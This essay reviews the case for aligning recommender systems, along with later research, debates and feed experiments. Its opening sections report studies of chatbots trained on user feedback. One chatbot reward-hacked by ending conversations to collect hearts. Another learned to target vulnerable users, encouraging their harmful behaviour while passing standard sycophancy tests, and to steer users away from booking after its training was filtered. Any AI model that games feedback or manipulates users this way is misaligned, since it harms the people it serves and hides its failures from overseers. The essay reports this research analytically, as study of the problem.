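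An experiment at Meta more clearly isolates the effect of rewarding approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a chatbot's message. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight given to these predictions, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
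|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight began ending conversations unnecessarily. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart to begin with, so a 28% increase means roughly 280 more hearts per million messages, while helpfulness fell 16%.

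Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a therapy chatbot talked to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify these users from details of their character and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

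Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a booking task, the chatbot then stopped falsely telling users that a failed booking had succeeded, but learned to talk them out of booking at all. This is close to the partial alignment that Vendrov and Nixon feared, and the fix made the failure harder to see. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the manipulation did not depend on long-range planning. But language models played the users, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward such behaviour.

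In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution story or scripting messages to a partner. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

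Among users who had evidently acted on the chatbot's help, those who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it gave fewer thumbs-up than average, but those who had adopted a false belief still gave more. This partly supports the post's preference for retrospective judgment, since some people recognized a mistake later, but that judgment is limited because people who haven't found out they were misled cannot regret it.

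### What carried over from recommenders

These studies show that chatbots and recommenders share a problem. Vendrov and Nixon made the stronger prediction that work on aligning recommenders would produce methods and knowledge useful for more capable AI. The clearest transfer of a method is contrary to what they hoped for. Han and colleagues drew on the way recommenders learn from clicks, views and likes, and so brought to chatbots the use of easily collected engagement signals and the reward hacking that comes with it.

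Warnings from work on recommenders have carried over too. Williams and colleagues cite earlier studies of recommenders as evidence that training on user feedback can encourage a system to influence people in harmful ways. Platforms that moved away from clicks and likes often turned to measures such as whether people keep coming back, which can reward addiction. Denton and colleagues, who devote part of their paper to lessons from recommenders, advise chatbot developers not to repeat this. But developers have no finished solution to copy, because optimizing recommenders for long-term wellbeing "remains an open challenge". *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), on aligning AI and institutions together, cites the paper that Vendrov and Nixon wrote with Stray, but a citation is only weak evidence of influence.

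Methods have mostly moved from AI alignment and language model research to recommenders, rather than the reverse. In 2021 Stray and colleagues used ideas from AI alignment to propose better recommenders. *Rec-R1* (2025) uses a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek's work on language models. A language model writes text for a recommender, such as a reworded search query, and is rewarded according to the quality of the resulting recommendations. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes one language model that suggests new interests for a user and another that checks the suggestions against user feedback. In live tests on a large platform, this system increased engagement, which is not the same as alignment in the post's sense. Even the control of recommenders through natural language, which Vendrov and Nixon had proposed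 and *CTRL-Rec* (2025) pursues, became much more practical once language models could understand such requests.

None of these papers reports a method that researchers developed to align a recommender and then used to align a more capable system. That doesn't refute Vendrov and Nixon, who forecast what would happen if more people did the work. But it weakens the case for starting now, because researchers can work on chatbots instead. Chatbots give them real users and attackers and feedback in ordinary language, and the work applies directly to the more capable systems that Vendrov and Nixon hoped to influence.

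## The dispute over harm and measurement, and the evidence since 2020

In July 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism gave the post third place and $250 in the forum's prize for May. Seven people voted, each using their own criteria. The writer of the announcement, who gave only a personal view, praised the post for connecting commercial products with longstanding problems in AI alignment, and liked that Vendrov and Nixon admitted how little confidence they had in their numbers. The writer left open whether recommenders would become a major focus for effective altruists, and welcomed a broad case for a new cause because later research could moderate its conclusions.

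### Shah's criticism and the 2021 correction

In the comments in 2021, Shah went through the four links Vendrov and Nixon had used to support their claims about harm. Two were news articles, which he disregarded on principle. One was a paper on what users believe about Facebook's algorithm. Shah could not see its relevance to harm to relationships, since it mostly seemed to describe people using Facebook to maintain them. The last was a study of phones and cognitive capacity. Shah distrusted single studies, and he asked why recommenders should be blamed when the cause could just as easily be email. He remained unsure whether recommenders were a major problem.

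Another commenter objected to a quotation at the top of the post, in which a former Facebook vice president said that the feedback loops his industry had created were "destroying how society works". The commenter quoted a study of adolescents in which digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. That is a correlation of about 0.06, and it covers all digital technology, not only recommenders.

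Shah thought the lack of a clear problem also undermined the case for trying to improve recommenders. A known fault gives people some idea of which changes would help. Without one, he wrote, there is "huge sign uncertainty", meaning nobody knows whether a given change would do good or harm overall.

Vendrov said that over the previous year he had come to agree with Shah about the evidence, and that he should have featured the harms less prominently. The correction of 18 October 2021 calls the evidence for them "quite weak and speculative". But he did not accept the point about sign uncertainty, because he thought several changes would be hugely positive in most possible worlds, including ones where recommenders cause no particular problem. His examples were optimizing for retrospective judgment, letting users give instructions in natural language, and opening recommenders' internals to researchers.

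Shah replied that each of these could go wrong. Suppose people can tell their feed what they want in ordinary language. Someone annoyed by a political opponent might ask for more examples of that side behaving badly and never ask for the opposite. If millions of people did this, they could become far more polarized than they were under the old algorithm, even though the system did exactly what they asked.

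Much of the post's case still holds after the correction. The argument about AGI alignment never depended on recommenders doing harm. Strictly speaking, the estimate of a million QALYs a year didn't either, because it assumes only that time on these services could be 1% better, which can be true even if recommenders are already good for people.

Uncertainty about whether a change helps or harms users weakens that estimate more. Suppose a change has a 60% chance of making users' time 1% better and a 40% chance of making it 1% worse. The expected gain is then 0.2%, or 200,000 QALYs a year. If the company could detect and reverse a harmful change, the expected gain would rise to 0.6%, or 600,000 QALYs a year. So the value of the work depends heavily on whether anyone can measure the result.

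Shah also asked why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' own staff. He could see an advantage only if the companies' incentives led them away from what was good. The post's economic model offers another answer, that companies underfund research their competitors can copy, but altruists would still need to know what that research should improve.

### Measuring alignment

Ted Sanders, who worked on Netflix's recommender, wrote that he did not know what the post meant by asking why recommenders weren't already aligned. He was certain that people would prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a random selection, so he considered the systems aligned in that basic sense. He did not know how to measure alignment beyond that, and without a measure he could not tell whether a company was making progress.

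One commenter doubted even the comparison with a random selection, because they had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which took up too much of their time. They suggested a minimal test of whether the user is better off with the recommender than without it. Another reply proposed user research. Netflix could ask people whether the service was improving their lives, then check whether their answers were related to how often autoplay drew them into another episode. It could also give less weight to what people watch late in a session and see whether they started searching for things themselves.

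Sanders agreed that people often say they want one thing and watch another, such as asking for uplifting documentaries but watching reality crime shows. But only a small fraction of Netflix's users rate anything, and he said that customization often fails because nobody uses it. He also asked whether, if Netflix served people what they said they wanted and more of them cancelled, that would show they truly preferred not to have Netflix.

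Sanders also commented that Netflix depends on subscriptions, which is a good reason to think it can't be very bad for most of its subscribers in their own judgment. It is weaker evidence that Netflix is as good as it could be, because someone who gets $30 of value from a $15 subscription will keep paying if a change to the recommender cuts that value to $20. Most of the platforms in the post are free, so even this limited evidence is missing for them.

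Retrospective judgment, the measure Vendrov favoured, avoids some of these problems. But a platform would have to predict most of these judgments from a small sample, and Shah pointed out that the predictions might be badly wrong for content unlike anything in the sample. If the people who answered were unrepresentative, the system could also take away the "mindless fun" that others wanted. A commenter suggested that mini-publics, small groups of citizens who deliberate together, should decide what a recommender aims for. Shah thought this might help but saw no strong reason to believe it would.

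### The follow-up paper

Vendrov and Nixon wrote a 2021 paper with Jonathan Stray and Steven Adler, of the Partnership on AI, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, of Berkeley, that made measurement one of its main subjects. They looked at how companies had already changed recommenders to serve particular values and found the same three steps in most cases.

The first step is to identify a problem, such as clickbait. Next, engineers make the problem detectable by a computer, usually by training a model on examples that people have labeled. Finally, they use the model to adjust the recommender. They can make reducing clickbait one of the system's training objectives, use the model when deciding which updates to launch, or move individual items down the ranking as the system serves them.

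Stray and colleagues thought this worked but was too slow and too reactive. Each problem takes months or years to fix, and companies tend to notice the problems that affect their own designers and those designers' friends. A fix can also create a problem that is harder to see, as when a company optimizes for time spent instead of clicks and gets less clickbait but more addiction. Facebook aimed directly at wellbeing in 2017 and 2018, when it changed several systems to promote "meaningful social interactions". But at the time of the paper it had published nothing about the effect on users, so the public could not tell whether the changes had worked.

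Vendrov and Nixon proposed four directions for research. One was to develop standard measures of alignment, borrowing from the wellbeing surveys that governments use. Another was to involve users and other affected people in the design. Their example was a volunteer food delivery service whose drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences. The models then voted on how to match donations with recipients, and the project's researchers reported that the results were better distributed and seemed fairer to the participants. The other two directions were to have recommenders learn values through continuing interaction with users, and to design around informed, deliberative judgment.

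These proposals partly answer Sanders's point because they describe things a company could measure. They do not show that a recommender tuned to those measures would leave users better off, which has to be tested by experiment.

### What users want compared with what they get

Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran the most direct test of the post's premise, an audit of Twitter reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

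Users rated the ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, users rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower, which reduces that figure to about 45%. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading them, but also slightly happier.

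This supports Vendrov and Nixon's claim that engagement is only weakly correlated with what users care about. A great deal of engineering had produced a very small improvement over showing the newest posts. The audit gives less support to the idea that recommenders leave people worse off, because the overall difference was still positive. It also surveyed people about single tweets rather than asking for a considered judgment about their time on Twitter.

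Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the tweets each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, which is a milder version of the failure Shah had imagined. The researchers could largely avoid this by ranking the less hostile tweet first when a user rated two equally, although they had only about twenty tweets per person.

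A later study of X (formerly Twitter) supports the same conclusion. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 users about their personal values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used an AI model to detect those values in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with them. Petrova (2026) reports a likely reason in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*. Posts that people liked or reposted generally matched their values, but posts they replied to matched less well, and X gives replies a lot of weight. People may want to read posts that conflict with their values, so this is weaker evidence about their preferences than asking them directly what they want.

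### Changing the feed

Evidence that a feed is poorly matched to its users does not show that changing it will help. In the largest early experiments, run during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In other tests, they removed reshared posts or showed users less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

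Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer one explanation for these null results. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not shift them. People who saw the algorithmic feed had started following conservative activists, and kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. But neither switch changed how people felt about the opposing party or significantly affected their wellbeing.

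Other researchers have had more success by changing which posts the algorithm favours. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder X feeds as they loaded, without X's cooperation. *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model identified posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. The 1,256 participants all had a fair amount of politics in their feeds. After three days of ordinary use, some saw fewer of these posts for a week and others saw more, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

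Participants who saw fewer of the posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny. Seeing fewer also lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but this had worn off by the final survey. The experiment shows that a feed's contents can affect hostility, but not how much hostility X's own algorithm adds.

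Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) reported a longer, larger test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The team, which included Stray and Hadfield-Menell from the 2021 paper, invited other researchers to submit ranking algorithms, chose three and added two of its own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension applied the five algorithms to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people randomly chosen from 9,386 participants, with 2,729 others as a control group.

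| Ranking algorithm | Change in hostility between parties (standard deviations) | Change in users' reported experience (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Promote constructive posts and demote toxic ones | −0.042 | No significant change |
| Add news from credible sources | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Show posts that challenge political stereotypes | No significant change | −0.064 |

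The algorithms made people slightly less hostile but slightly worsened their experience of the platforms. This is close to what Shah meant by sign uncertainty, since whether the change was good depends on which outcome matters more. The researchers suggest that the experience may have worsened because news about the other side is unpleasant to read, or because the extension removed posts people valued from accounts they had chosen to follow. The algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones did best, reducing hostility without making users' experience significantly worse.

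The effect on the companies was small. Participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. This supports Vendrov's view that companies need not lose much if they stop optimizing purely for engagement, although these algorithms were designed to reduce political conflict rather than to serve each user's own values.

The Challenge also found no effect on wellbeing, but this is little evidence against the post's estimate of a million QALYs. If someone's daily hour on these services became 1% better, their average wellbeing for the day would rise by about 0.04%, far too little for a survey of a few thousand people to detect. Vendrov and Nixon also expected better recommenders to improve the rest of people's lives, and perhaps to have a larger effect there. The null results are evidence against large effects of that kind, at least from the changes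 tested so far and within a few months.

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people, while everyone else kept posting as before. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that such experiments miss how ranking affects what people post, and so what is available to everybody. For this reason, the Challenge's researchers expect larger benefits if a platform adopts their algorithms for all its users. They may be right, but creators could also learn to imitate whatever the algorithm rewards, as len.hoang.lnh had warned.

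### Feed controls and later calls for the work

The filter for text that makes people angry has come closest to a working test of the three products sketched in the post. Piccardi and colleagues' extension worked in much the same way and briefly reduced anger. Stray and colleagues reported in 2021 that technology companies had made some use of ideas similar to the monthly review of recommendations, sometimes calling them "the regret test".

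Researchers have also built ways for people to tell a feed what they care about. *CTRL-Rec* lets them do this in natural language, while *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that reorder a user's own Twitter feed by personal values. Across 188 reordered feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). Users could tell the two feeds apart, though less easily when they combined several values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar browser extension from Epstein's team, and Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that only echo people's tastes.

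Sanders had questioned whether many people would use such controls. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, 24% said they were already using X's chronological feed, although the algorithmic feed was the default. These participants were members of a survey panel, and switching feeds takes much less effort than describing one's values, but 24% is still far above the 1% that Vendrov had guessed would use a switch for inflammatory political news.

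Governments can also change the default, which affects people who never open the settings. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that Australia's government has moved towards making chronological feeds the default. Based on the evidence from Twitter, Australian users might then like the political posts in their feeds a little more and other posts slightly less. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that users' political views would hardly change.

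Effective altruists have returned to the cause several times. *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, posted on the forum by February 2020, gave a much more ambitious account of the benefits. It suggested that aligned recommenders could direct donors to more effective charities, perhaps saving hundreds of thousands of lives, and could help diagnose and treat mental illness. That December, after 80,000 Hours interviewed the technology critic Tristan Harris, *Looking for collaborators after last 80k podcast* asked for help with more detailed arguments and rough calculations.

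According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, some members of its team have since moved on to building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender that will let people use and create customized feeds on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Bluesky runs on an open protocol, so they do not have to persuade a large company to adopt their algorithms first.
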